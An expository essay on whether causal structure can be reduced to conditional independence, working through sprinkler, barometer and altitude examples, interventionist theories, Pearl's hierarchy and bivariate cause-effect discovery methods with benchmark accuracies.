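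Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes of random directed acyclic graphs* that the expected size of a randomly chosen graph's class stays below a fixed limit, however many variables there are. But this result treats all graphs as equally likely, and most possible graphs have many arrows. With ten variables, the median class in Gillispie and Perlman's count has 25 arrows out of a possible 45.

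Jahn and colleagues expect real causal structures to be sparser. They prove that if the average number of arrows per variable stays fixed, the classes grow almost exponentially with the number of variables. Sparse graphs contain many arrows from a variable with no causes to a variable with no other cause, and reversing any such arrow leaves the independencies unchanged. Twenty such arrows that share no variables are enough for a class of over a million graphs.

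If there are hidden common causes, even which variables are adjacent in the graph may be uncertain. Suppose that shade, which nobody has measured, keeps the pavement wet and also makes it slippery by encouraging moss. A result of Jahn and colleagues implies that adding a direct arrow from rain to slipperiness would then change none of the independencies among the measured variables.

The size of a class matters to researchers because it shows how much they would still have to learn from experiments or background knowledge. It matters less for assessing the reductive thesis, since a single pair of graphs could refute the thesis if no further probabilities distinguished the two graphs.

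### Any order will do

Without faithfulness, the independencies determine much less about the causal graph. We can list the variables in any order and apply Spohn's definition of direct causes as if that were their order in time. Each variable then gets arrows from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. The resulting graph always satisfies the Markov and minimality conditions.

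The effect appears in a four-variable version of the example that leaves out the season and assumes the sprinkler runs independently of the rain. It rains on a quarter of days, and the sprinkler runs on one day in seven. The pavement is wet on 98% of days with both, 90% of days with rain alone, 80% of days with the sprinkler alone and 1% of days with neither. It is slippery on 75% of wet days and 1% of dry ones.

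If we list rain first, then the sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, the recipe gives the sensible graph, with three arrows:

rain → wet ← sprinkler, wet → slippery

Now list wetness first, then the sprinkler, slipperiness and rain. The sprinkler ran on 38% of wet days, against 14% of all days, so it gets an arrow from wetness. Slipperiness also gets one, and it needs no other, since it is independent of the sprinkler given wetness. Rain depends on wetness too. On wet days it depends on the sprinkler as well, because it rained on 97% of the wet days when the sprinkler was off and on only 29% of those when it was on. The result has four arrows:

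wet → sprinkler, wet → slippery, wet → rain, sprinkler → rain

Read causally, this graph implies that wet pavements cause sprinklers to turn on and rain to fall. Yet each of the 16 combinations of values has the same probability under one graph as under the other.

The two graphs differ in how many probabilities they need. A full table of the combinations takes 15. The sensible graph takes 8: one each for rain and the sprinkler, four for wetness and two for slipperiness. The other graph takes 9: one for wetness, two each for the sprinkler and slipperiness, and four for rain. Those nine must also balance exactly to make rain and the sprinkler independent, because the graph doesn't guarantee it.

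Faithfulness excludes the four-arrow graph, because the graph fails to entail that rain and the sprinkler are independent. Frugality, the condition that the true graph has the fewest arrows of all the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, also excludes it. Minimality does not, because removing any one of the graph's arrows would violate the Markov condition. Minimality excludes a graph only if the Markov condition still holds after some of its arrows are removed, whereas frugality also excludes a graph if one with arrows in other directions satisfies the Markov condition with fewer arrows.

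If any graph is faithful to the probabilities, frugality and faithfulness select the same graphs. If two variables are adjacent in a faithful graph, no set of other variables separates them, so every graph that satisfies the Markov condition must join them too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which no graph is faithful. Frugality still applies there, since some graphs have fewer arrows than others.

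### Could simplicity be part of what causation is?

A reductionist might define the causal graph as the simplest one that satisfies the Markov condition. There is a precedent in "best-system" accounts of laws of nature, which hold that the laws are the generalisations in whichever description of the world best combines simplicity with information. On these accounts, simplicity is part of what makes something a law, as well as a guide to finding laws.

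This definition would rule out the four-arrow graph, but it would not distinguish the three season graphs. Markov equivalent graphs have the same adjacencies and therefore the same number of arrows. Counting parameters doesn't distinguish the three graphs either, since each needs 17 (a full probability table would need 63).

The definition also gives wrong answers in some possible cases. We can keep the probabilities of the four-variable example but change what the variables stand for. Wetness becomes camping, the sprinkler becomes swimming, slipperiness becomes toasting marshmallows, and rain becomes coming home tired. Camping leads people to swim, to toast marshmallows and to get tired, but a swim refreshes campers just enough to make swimming and tiredness independent overall. The true graph is now the one with four arrows, but in the simplest graph tiredness and swimming cause camping.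 A definition of causation has to be correct even in cases like this, where the exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence.

Simplicity also depends on the choice of variables. In the hypertension example, anxiety and weight were independent and normally distributed with equal variance. We can replace them with their sum and their difference, which carry the same information and are also independent. Blood pressure depends on the sum alone, so the new graph needs one arrow instead of two. That hardly shows the sum is the real cause. Best-system theorists face the same problem with laws, and a common answer is to admit only natural quantities. A reductionist about causation could give the same answer, but would have to explain which quantities are natural without mentioning what they cause.

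### Letting time decide

Spohn chooses among the three equivalent graphs by requiring causes to precede their effects. A season begins before the rain that falls in it, so the season comes first in the order and both of its arrows must point away from it. This leaves only Pearl's graph. The pavement gets wet later, which also rules out the graph in which wetness comes first.

This gives the right answer, but all the directions come from the dates. Causation would then reduce to conditional independence together with time order, which is a weaker thesis than a reduction to independence alone. Spohn's requirement also rules out simultaneous and backward causation by definition. He mentions that some philosophers object to the requirement, but does not discuss their reasons.

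Time order can also overrule the causal direction inferred from correlations. Suppose that forgetful people are less likely to take an umbrella in the morning, that morning umbrellas correlate with afternoon rain, and that forgetfulness is independent of rain. This pattern makes the umbrella a collider between forgetfulness and rain, so if no common cause is missing, the rain causes the umbrella. But the umbrella came first. For such conflicts, Verma and Pearl suggest a hidden common cause, here the morning's clouds. Applied to these three variables, Spohn's definition counts the umbrella as a cause of the rain. Adding the clouds to the set corrects this, so Spohn's definition still needs the all-inclusive net even though it uses time order.

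### Adding variables

Papineau points out that a reductionist doesn't need time order if there are enough variables. In California, randomly scheduled cloud seeding could play the same role as the gene for anxiety in the hypertension example, because it affects the rain but is independent of the season. Rain is then an unshielded collider between the season and the seeding, so the season causes rain.

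The line between the season and the sprinkler still has no direction, because the independencies also fit a graph in which the sprinkler causes the season and the season causes rain. To determine the direction, we need another variable, such as power cuts that stop the sprinkler at any time of year. A variable such as temperature, if it depends only on the season, would not help. Adding it alone would expand the class from three graphs to four, because the independencies would also fit a graph in which temperature causes the season.

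The theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that Papineau cites guarantees that there is always a possible variable that would decide between the graphs. But a variable that would decide the other way is also possible. Something that correlated with the season but not with rain would show that rain causes the season. The probabilities of the original five variables are compatible with either addition, so only variables that actually exist can decide between the graphs.

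There may be no variables that correlate with rain but not with the season. In a simple world where only the season and pure chance affect rain, anything that correlates with rain does so through the season or because it is an effect of rain, so it normally correlates with the season as well. If a dice roll determined whether it rained, the roll would be a further variable, correlated with rain but not with the season. But if the chance is irreducible, there is no such variable to measure.

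A reductionist might say that the missing variable is the noise term for rain, a quantity that is independent of the season and, together with the season, determines whether it rains. But we can just as easily construct a quantity that is independent of rain and, together with rain, determines the season. Papineau accepts that such misleading systems of equations exist. He replies that some are not genuinely lawlike, that others do not fit into larger systems with more variables, and that others confuse the macroscopic with the microscopic. This reply may well succeed for his current theory, which takes laws for granted, but someone who has only correlations to work with cannot use it.

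### Denying that there is a direction

Finally, a reductionist could accept that the independencies fit both directions and say that in the simple world there is no fact about whether the season causes rain or rain causes the season. The partly directed graph would then represent every causal fact in that world. Verma and Pearl come close to this view when they separate the features of a model that data can support from those that "serve merely for representational convenience". They are writing about evidence, but a reductionist could apply the same distinction to the world.

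This reply is consistent, and it removes the counterexample, because the three graphs no longer represent different causal structures. But it makes the direction of causation depend on facts that seem to have nothing to do with it. Suppose power cuts are the only thing besides the season and chance that affects the sprinkler. The season then causes the sprinkler to run. If the power supply became perfectly reliable, there might no longer be a fact about which causes which, even though a gardener who waters the lawn because it is summer would still do so for the same reason.

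The graphs also imply different results if someone ran the sprinkler all through January. If the sprinkler causes the season, running it would make summer more likely. If the season causes the sprinkler to run, running it would not affect the season. A reductionist who denies that there is a causal direction here must also deny that there is a fact about which of these would happen.

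## The barometer and the storm: what interventions add

When atmospheric pressure drops, barometers fall and storms often follow. Barometer readings and storms therefore correlate, but nobody can start a storm by pushing a barometer's needle down. The three season graphs shared all their probabilities but differed on the result of a similar intervention, running the sprinkler in January. Interventionists hold that causal claims are about the results of interventions. If they are right, the reductive thesis is true only if the probabilities determine those results.

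### Seeing the needle fall and pushing it down

Suppose that pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Write L for low pressure, B for a falling barometer and S for a storm. The graph is B ← L → S, so the Markov condition gives

P(L, B, S) = P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L)

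Someone who sees the barometer fall needs an ordinary conditional probability:

P(B) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(B and S) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223

P(S | B) = 0.223 / 0.34 ≈ 0.66

On an average day the chance of a storm is 0.31. The falling needle is evidence of a storm because it raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to about 0.79.

Now suppose that someone forces the needle down. This overrides the barometer's usual cause, so we delete the factor P(B | L) and keep the other two:

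P(L, S | do(B)) = P(L) × P(S | L)

Adding up the cases with and without low pressure gives

P(S | do(B)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

When someone holds a barometer's needle down, the chance of a storm is the same as on an average day, because the needle's position then gives no information about the pressure, and so none about the weather.

The second calculation relied on the graph. Two chains are Markov equivalent to this fork and can generate exactly the same probabilities, but they give different answers about interventions:

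| Graph | Chance of a storm if someone forces the needle down | Chance of a storm if someone lowers the pressure | Chance that the barometer falls if someone lowers the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| barometer ← pressure → storm | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| barometer → pressure → storm | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| storm → pressure → barometer | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

If there is a fact about what would happen to the weather if someone pushed the needle, the probabilities of these three variables do not determine it.

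### Woodward's conditions

Some philosophers have tried to explain causation through human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They meant this as a reduction. Everyone knows from childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and they argued that people can have this experience without already having the concept of a cause.

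In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward explains why free action is not enough. An experimenter could watch the pressure and freely choose to push the needle down only when the pressure was low. With our numbers, storms would follow 80% of these pushes. Or an experimenter could freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because of a placebo effect. In both cases the correlation survives free action, although the barometer does not cause the storm and the drug does not cause the recovery.

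Earthquakes raise another difficulty, because no agent can move continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that earthquakes resemble the small-scale models that seismologists can manipulate. But a model can look like an earthquake without working like one, so the resemblance has to be between their causes. The account then relies on the notion of causation it was meant to explain, and is no longer a reduction.

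Woodward drops free action and specifies what kind of change would reveal a cause. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a variable I that meets four conditions:

1. I alone determines X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
4. I leaves unchanged every cause of Y that is not on the path from I through X to Y.

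Nudging the needle while the pressure still moves it violates the first condition. The placebo violates the second, and so does lowering the needle by lowering the air pressure. The experimenter who watches the pressure violates the third. An intervention doesn't have to involve a person. A rusty gear that jams the needle can be an intervention, as long as the rust didn't come from damp air that also affects storms.

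In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward uses interventions to define three kinds of cause:

- X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability.
- X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while further interventions held all the other variables in the set fixed.
- X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while further interventions held fixed the variables that are not on that chain.

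Recall the engine whose friction heats it exactly as much as its cooler cools it. Starting this engine would not change its temperature, so running is not a total cause of temperature. It is not a direct cause either, since it acts only through friction and the cooler. But if someone held the cooler off, starting the engine would make it hotter, so running is a contributing cause. (Michael Strevens disputes whether this definition can handle cancelling paths without further assumptions.)

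An intervention can be possible even if people could not carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can adjust it. Woodward suggests that an intervention is possible in the relevant sense if some well-supported theory describes it coherently and determines what would follow. But his account still makes causation depend on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, and the actual pattern of correlations does not obviously include such facts.

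### An openly circular theory

All four conditions refer to causing or affecting, so they cannot reduce causation to anything else. Woodward acknowledges this and thinks critics who call such theories circular have understated the point, because an intervention has to meet several causal conditions besides being a cause of X.

Woodward gives two reasons why the theory is still informative. The first is that the conditions for an intervention don't specify whether X causes Y. Someone can establish that a hand on the needle is an intervention without knowing whether barometers cause storms, and can then find out by pushing the needle and watching the weather. We couldn't learn anything from experiments if we had to know their results before we could recognise them as experiments. Woodward thinks Pearl's definition is less secure on this point, because it requires an intervention on X to leave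 every other mechanism intact, apparently including any mechanism by which X affects Y.

Woodward's other reason for thinking the theory is not trivial is that it has consequences its rivals dispute. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, interventionists count the failure as a cause, because watering the plant would have saved it. A simple process account does not count it as a cause, because no energy or momentum passed from the gardener to the plant. Interventionists would also have called Newtonian gravity causal even if it had really acted at a distance, with nothing travelling between the sun and the planets.

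These are good reasons to use the theory, but they don't make it an account of what causation consists in. To explain whether barometers cause storms, it appeals to other causal facts, such as whether the hand affects the pressure. Those facts need explaining in turn, and the theory never reaches facts that are not causal. Woodward (2015) therefore presents interventionism as a contribution to methodology, not a thesis about the metaphysics of causation. Henning Strandin proposes to restate it so that nobody could mistake it for a conceptual analysis.

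A reduction might still be possible if someone could describe interventions without mentioning causes. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, uses the barometer to show why this is difficult. The claim that there would have been no storm if the barometer had read higher is true if we imagine that the reading was higher because the pressure was higher, but it does not show that barometers cause storms. We need a reason to imagine the needle moving while the pressure stays the same. Ruling that the past must stay fixed would be arbitrary and would build the direction of time into causation.

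The philosopher David Lewis proposed a small "miracle" instead, a local breach of the laws of nature just before the needle moves. McDonald reports that philosophers still dispute whether miracles work as well as Woodward's interventions, but thinks that many problem cases count against the reduction. Even if miracles worked, causation would reduce to laws and counterfactuals, not to conditional independence.

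### Papineau's objections

Papineau doubts that actions or interventions explain anything about causation that conditional correlations do not. He first points out that ordinary actions are seldom interventions in Woodward's sense. For instance, a parent's choice of an expensive school is not an intervention, because it depends on income, which also affects exam results in other ways. If actions generally were interventions, researchers could discover the effects of people's choices just by recording what followed, without worrying about confounding.

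Papineau also denies that predicting the results of actions requires a special kind of probability. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, learning that someone had started smoking would still be a good reason to predict cancer, but it wouldn't give that person a reason to stop. Rational people choose actions for what they will cause, so Papineau explains rational action in terms of causation, not the other way round. This is an objection to Menzies and Price. It has less force against Woodward, because he requires only that an intervention be possible and defines it without mentioning agents.

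Another of Papineau's objections applies to Woodward directly. He calls the notion of an intervention "just a technical way of articulating the point" that causal influence is correlation conditional on the effect's other causes. The barometer bears this out. Apart from the barometer, the only candidate cause of storms in the example is pressure. We can take the chance of a storm given a falling barometer at each level of pressure, and weight it by how common that pressure is:

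P(S | B, L) × P(L) + P(S | B, not L) × P(not L) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31

This is the answer for the forced needle, although every term is an ordinary probability and nobody has touched the barometer.

However, the formula works only if we know which variables to hold fixed, namely the other causes of storms. Papineau accepts this, and suggests that Woodward could have been more ambitious. If correlations could identify the other causes, Woodward could use correlations to define interventions and avoid the circularity. Papineau doesn't think correlations can always identify these causes, and suspects that Woodward's theory inherits some of the problems of probabilistic theories.

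The formula also requires the barometer sometimes to fall when pressure is normal. If the barometer were perfect, falling on all low-pressure days and no others, P(S | B, not L) would have no value, because the combination of B and not L would never occur. The barometer would never vary once the pressure was fixed, so its correlation with storms given the pressure would be undefined. Yet if someone forced the needle down, the probability of a storm would still be 0.31. In this case, a claim about an intervention does more than restate a conditional correlation. Papineau can appeal to the laws that connect pressure with storms, but someone who has only the correlations cannot.

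Woodward's encyclopedia entry gives an algebraic example of what correlations leave open. Here is a version with simple numbers, in which U and V are noise terms:

Y = X + U

Z = X + Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 2X + W, where W = U + V. If we replace the second equation with this one, X, Y and Z keep the same values in every case. But an intervention on Y would change Z under the original pair of equations but not under the new pair.

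On Papineau's current theory, the new pair has the wrong form because its noise terms, U and W, are correlated, since W contains U. An interventionist can answer that correlated noise may come from a common cause of Y and Z that the model omits. The probabilities of X, Y and Z don't rule this out, so Papineau's test works only once the model includes all the common causes.

### Pearl's three levels

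Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. An associational question is how likely a storm is, given that the barometer has fallen. An interventional question is how likely a storm would be if someone pushed the needle down. A counterfactual question is whether, given that the barometer fell and a storm came, the storm would still have come if someone had held the needle up.

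*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented medical example to show how observations, interventions and counterfactuals can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps them and harms everyone else. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show, so 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could measure this last figure directly, because nobody can observe how a patient who died untreated would have fared with the drug.

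A set of structural equations, together with probabilities for the noise terms, answers questions at all three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues ask whether the answers at one level determine the answers at the next. They say that a level collapses into a lower one, for a given model, if every model that gives the same answers as the given model at the lower level also gives the same answers at the higher level. They prove that the levels almost never collapse, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem.

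The theorem assumes that some structural model describes the system, with finitely many observed variables, finitely many values for each, and no causal cycles. It doesn't assume faithfulness or causal sufficiency, so hidden common causes may link any of the variables.

"Almost never" here means with probability zero. Bareinboim and colleagues represent the models as points in a space, treating models that agree on all three levels as one point, and prove that those with a collapse take up no volume. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of being one of them. Such models can still exist. For instance, if one variable is a coin toss and another copies it, the answers about association and intervention together determine the counterfactual ones.

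Such exceptions arise only between the upper two levels. Associations never determine the effects of interventions, since for every model there is another with the same probabilities but different effects of interventions. If any of the observed variables correlate, we can construct the other model by letting a single hidden variable determine all of them, with no arrows between the observed variables. In the barometer example, this hidden variable would have eight values, one for each combination of pressure, barometer and storm. Seeing low pressure would still raise the chance of a storm to 0.8, but creating low pressure would leave it at 0.31.

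An example in which none of the variables correlate needs an effect that doesn't show up in the observed data. Bareinboim and colleagues construct one with two hidden coins. Patients get a treatment if the coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads, and treated patients also recover if the first lands tails and the second heads. Normally this last rule never applies, because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent. But if a doctor treated everyone, the recovery rate would rise from a half to three quarters.

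Bareinboim and colleagues write that if the levels did collapse, our talk of causation would be "no more than mere figures of speech". Their proof shows that the probabilities of a fixed set of variables never determine all the effects of interventions on them. The result concerns inference, and they stress that it still allows causal discovery with extra assumptions such as faithfulness.

The theorem is less decisive against the reductive thesis. The reductionist Papineau describes never claimed that three variables were enough. If a single hidden variable controlled the pressure, the barometer and the storm, adding it to the set would show that it screens them off from one another. The theorem also applies to the larger set, and to any finite set after that. But a reductionist can say that once the set includes everything, no hidden variable is left. The remaining models are those without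 hidden common causes, such as the fork and the two chains in the table. We can see without the theorem that these models still predict different results from interventions.

The theorem also compares mathematical models, and rests on the assumption that each describes a different possible world. A reductionist rejects this assumption, holding that two models cannot describe different possible worlds if they agree on all the probabilities there are. Either at most one of them describes the causal facts correctly, or the facts on which they differ do not exist. The second option means denying, as with the season graphs, that there is a fact about what an intervention would do, and the theorem doesn't show that this denial is wrong.

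In a Pittsburgh talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) challenged the claim that Bareinboim and colleagues had proved irreducibility. Mohseni announced a general reduction of interventional propositions to probabilistic ones in the same structural models, along with a representation theorem for causal reasoning in the style of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that people whose probabilities for a series of coin tosses do not depend on the order of the results reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. They need not believe that objective biases exist.

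A causal counterpart might treat causal structure as a by-product of how someone's probabilities relate to one another. But since the probabilities of the observed variables never determine the effects of interventions, a successful reduction must also use other probabilities, perhaps for hidden variables or for the interventions themselves.

### A variable for "observed or set"

The statistician Philip Dawid brings interventions into the probabilities directly. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe his approach as one that defines causality by conditional independence among decisions, observations and consequences, without counterfactuals or structural equations. The device is an extra variable, which we can call R for "regime". It records whether X took its value in the ordinary way or whether someone set it. To say that the relation between X and Y is unconfounded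 is then to say that Y is independent of R given X:

P(Y | X, observed) = P(Y | X, set)

In other words, once we know the value of X, how X came to have that value makes no difference to Y. Pressure passes this test, because the chance of a storm given low pressure is 0.8 in either regime. Since storms also depend on pressure, pressure causes storms. The barometer fails the test, because the chance of a storm given a falling needle is 0.66 if we observe the fall and 0.31 if someone forces it. In the "set" regime the chance of a storm is 0.31 whether the needle is up or down, so the barometer has no effect on storms.

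We can even derive the figure of 0.31 without drawing an arrow. Suppose that pressure is independent of whether someone sets the barometer, and that storms are independent of this too, given the barometer and the pressure. Then

P(S | B, set) = P(S | B, L) × P(L) + P(S | B, not L) × P(not L)

which is the weighted average from before. The assumptions that did the causal work are now two statements of independence.

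This looks very much like the reductive thesis, but R is an unusual variable. Perhaps nobody ever sets the pressure of the atmosphere. In that case "set" has no frequency in the actual world, and the independence compares actual probabilities with hypothetical ones. A reductionist would have to explain what makes the hypothetical ones true. If someone did set the barometer on days chosen by coin toss, R would be an ordinary variable, much like the random cloud seeding in the season example, and a reductionist could use it freely.

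We also have to restrict what counts as "setting" the needle. Suppose R records whether an experimenter has set the needle, and the experimenter watches the pressure, setting the needle down on low-pressure days and up on all others. In that "set" regime, storms follow 80% of falls and 10% of rises, so the barometer seems to cause storms. To exclude this regime, we again need Woodward's conditions that the setting must not depend on the pressure and must not affect storms by another route.

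We could describe the procedure without causal words by saying that a coin toss selects the days and a clamp holds the needle down. The independence would then be a statistical fact about clamps and weather. But clamping the needle on days chosen by the coin shows what barometers cause, whereas clamping it on days chosen by the watchful experimenter does not, because pressure influences the experimenter and not the coin. Dawid's variable therefore moves causation into the choice of regime, where it is still present but easier to test.

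### Which actions count as interventions

In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show how much depends on that choice. They imagine a conversation between Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities A and B, and Sofia, who is sure that A causes B. She predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar's first attempt fails to fix B at 5, so she asks him to try again. His second attempt fixes B at 5, but A now always equals 1. Rather than concede, Sofia tells him that he has intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, B is 5 and the distribution of A is unchanged, and Sofia says she was right.

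The experiment could not have disproved her prediction that A's distribution would stay the same, because she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if it leaves that distribution unchanged. Her prediction would therefore hold even if B caused A.

One can defend the barometer as a cause of storms in the same way. On the graph barometer → pressure → storm, forcing the needle down should raise the chance of low pressure from 0.3 to 0.79. If someone tries it and the chance stays at 0.3, a defender of the graph can reply that the push must also have interfered with the pressure, by breaking its usual dependence on the barometer. On this interpretation, the push intervened on two variables, and the graph predicts the results correctly.

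Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Suppose we count an action as an intervention on certain variables if it gives them the intended probabilities conditional on their direct causes in the model, leaves the conditional probabilities of all other variables unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the graph forbids. Under this definition, which sounds like a reasonable reading of the textbooks, no action can refute any model that fits the original observations.

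They also show that the problem is hard to avoid, because the following four requirements together lead back to the same interpretation:

- If an action produces exactly the probabilities that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action does not count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
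- An action that creates dependencies the graph forbids does not count as an intervention.

To prove this, suppose an action counts as some intervention. By the last requirement, its results fit the graph, so the model contains an intervention, perhaps a complicated one on every variable, that predicts them exactly. By the first requirement, the action also counts as this new intervention, and by the third, considering the new intervention doesn't change how we originally classified the action. The second requirement then implies that the two interventions have the same predictions, so the original prediction had to be correct.

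To make causal models testable, we have to give up at least one requirement. We could insist, for example, that every intervention completely cut its target off from its usual causes, and reject a model if only a subtler intervention would explain the results. Or we could count only the simplest action that puts the needle in the right position as the intervention on the barometer. Moving the needle with a finger is simpler than doing that and also manipulating the atmosphere, so the unchanged weather would refute the graph in which barometers cause storms. These are sensible policies for scientists, but adopting them doesn't establish what the finger actually did.

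Woodward has a better answer, because his conditions refer to the real causes of storms and not to the arrows of the model under test. If the finger touches only the needle, the push is an intervention on the barometer, even if a defender of the other graph denies it. To use this answer, the experimenter must already know something about what fingers affect. The probabilities before and after the push cannot provide that knowledge, because they would be the same if the finger had also broken a link from the needle to the pressure.

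## Altitude and temperature: finding direction from two variables

Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower average temperatures. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) ask whether someone given only the two columns of numbers, without labels, could tell which was the cause. Conditional independence cannot settle this, because the two variables correlate and there is no third one to condition on, so the graphs with the arrow in either direction are Markov equivalent. Any method that finds a direction has to use other features of the joint distribution and assume something about the equations that produced it. Mooij and colleagues also assume that the variables have no hidden common cause, that there is no feedback between them, and that the stations were not selected based on a common effect of altitude and temperature.

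### Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise

In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed that linear equations can reveal a direction if the noise is not normally distributed, or "Gaussian". Two fair coins are enough to see why. Let X and N be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

Y = X + N

There are four equally likely cases:

| X | N | Y | Y − X | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
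| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Regressing Y on X finds the straight line in X that predicts Y with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 1/1 = 1. The residual, the part of Y that the line misses, is Y − X = N, which is independent of X.

Now regress X on Y. The variance of Y is 2, so the slope is 1/2 and the residual is

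X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2

This residual is uncorrelated with Y, because their product is (X² − N²)/2, which is zero in every row of the table. But the two are not independent. The residual is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and always +1 or −1 when Y is 0. A linear equation with independent noise therefore fits in the direction X → Y but not in the direction Y → X.

Suppose instead that X and N are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The slopes are the same as before, and (X − N)/2 is again uncorrelated with X + N. But jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so both directions leave independent residuals. If we plot X against N, the normal variables form a round cloud of points, which looks the same when we turn the axes by 45 degrees to measure X + N and X − N. The coins form the corners of a square, which the same turn makes into a diamond. A 1950s theorem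 due to Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich implies that a linear equation leaves independent residuals in both directions only if the cause and the noise are both normal.

### Curved relations

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea to curves in 2009. Their additive noise model is

Y = f(X) + N

where f can be almost any function and N is independent of X. To apply it, we fit a curve in each direction and choose the direction in which the residuals are independent of the predictor. A curved f usually reveals the direction even if the noise is normal. Where the curve is steep, a given amount of noise in Y corresponds to a narrow range of X, and where it is flat, to a wide one. Seen from Y, the spread of X therefore changes from place to place. With the coins, no curve could rescue the wrong direction, because X has no spread at all when Y is 2 but can take either value when Y is 0.

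The method relies on the noise being additive in the true direction. Imagine a machine that sets Y to 2, 0 or −2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If Y is not 0, the machine sets X to Y/2. If Y is 0, it tosses a coin M to decide whether X is +1 or −1. X and Y then have exactly the same joint probabilities as they did with the two coins, but here Y causes X, and both methods would get the direction wrong. Researchers may reasonably regard such machines as rare, but because they are possible, the direction of causation cannot consist in the joint distribution of the two variables alone.

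### The algorithmic Markov condition

Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a more general principle in 2010. They start from the idea that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into the effect. If a weather service built more stations in the mountains, temperatures at a given altitude would stay the same, but the typical altitude of a station with a given temperature would change.

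In the coin example, suppose someone loads the coin for X so that it lands on +1 with probability p. The rule for getting Y from X stays the same. If we describe the same system starting from Y, the probability that Y is 2 becomes p/2, and the probability that X is +1 given that Y is 0 becomes p. Both depend on p, so anyone who knows the distribution of Y can work out part of the rule for X given Y.

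Usually we have only one distribution and cannot observe how it changes. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore measure information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Two objects are algorithmically independent if having one does not shorten the shortest description of the other. Under the algorithmic Markov condition, each object is algorithmically independent of objects that are not its effects, given its direct causes. The condition applies even to single objects. For example, if two essays share long passages, probably one was copied from the other or both were copied from a third.

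For two variables, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, give the consequence. If X causes Y, and the distribution of X and the mechanism are algorithmically independent, then, up to a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

The left-hand side is then the length of the shortest description of the joint distribution, because the two parts of that description share no information that could shorten it. The right-hand side is the length of another description of the same distribution, so it cannot be smaller. But the two sides can be equal. For example, two normal variables with the same variance have mirror-image descriptions in the two directions, so we cannot use the principle to infer which direction is causal.

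No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) uses an ordinary file-compression program. To test whether altitude causes temperature, we would sort the stations by altitude, list the changes in temperature from one station to the next, and compress the list. We would then sort the stations by temperature, compress the list of changes in altitude, and choose the direction in which sorting by the supposed cause saves more space.

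### Scores on real data

Researchers test these methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of pairs of variables for which experts already know the causal direction. The variables include altitude and temperature. In 2014, the collection had 100 pairs from 37 datasets. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), it now has 108 pairs and is the only widely accepted real-world benchmark for this problem. Many tests use about 100 of the pairs and give less weight to those from the same source.

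Guessing would be right half the time. In 2014 Mooij and colleagues reported an accuracy of 63%, give or take 10 points, for Hoyer's additive noise method. Recent comparisons include one by *FoundCause* (2026), which presents a model trained in advance to discover causal structure:

| Method | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise (two versions) | 49.8% and 54.6% | *FoundCause* |
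| Additive noise | 60.4% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| FoundCause | 68.4% | *FoundCause* |
| Rate-distortion description length | 71.9% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| File compression | 74.7% | Stienstra |
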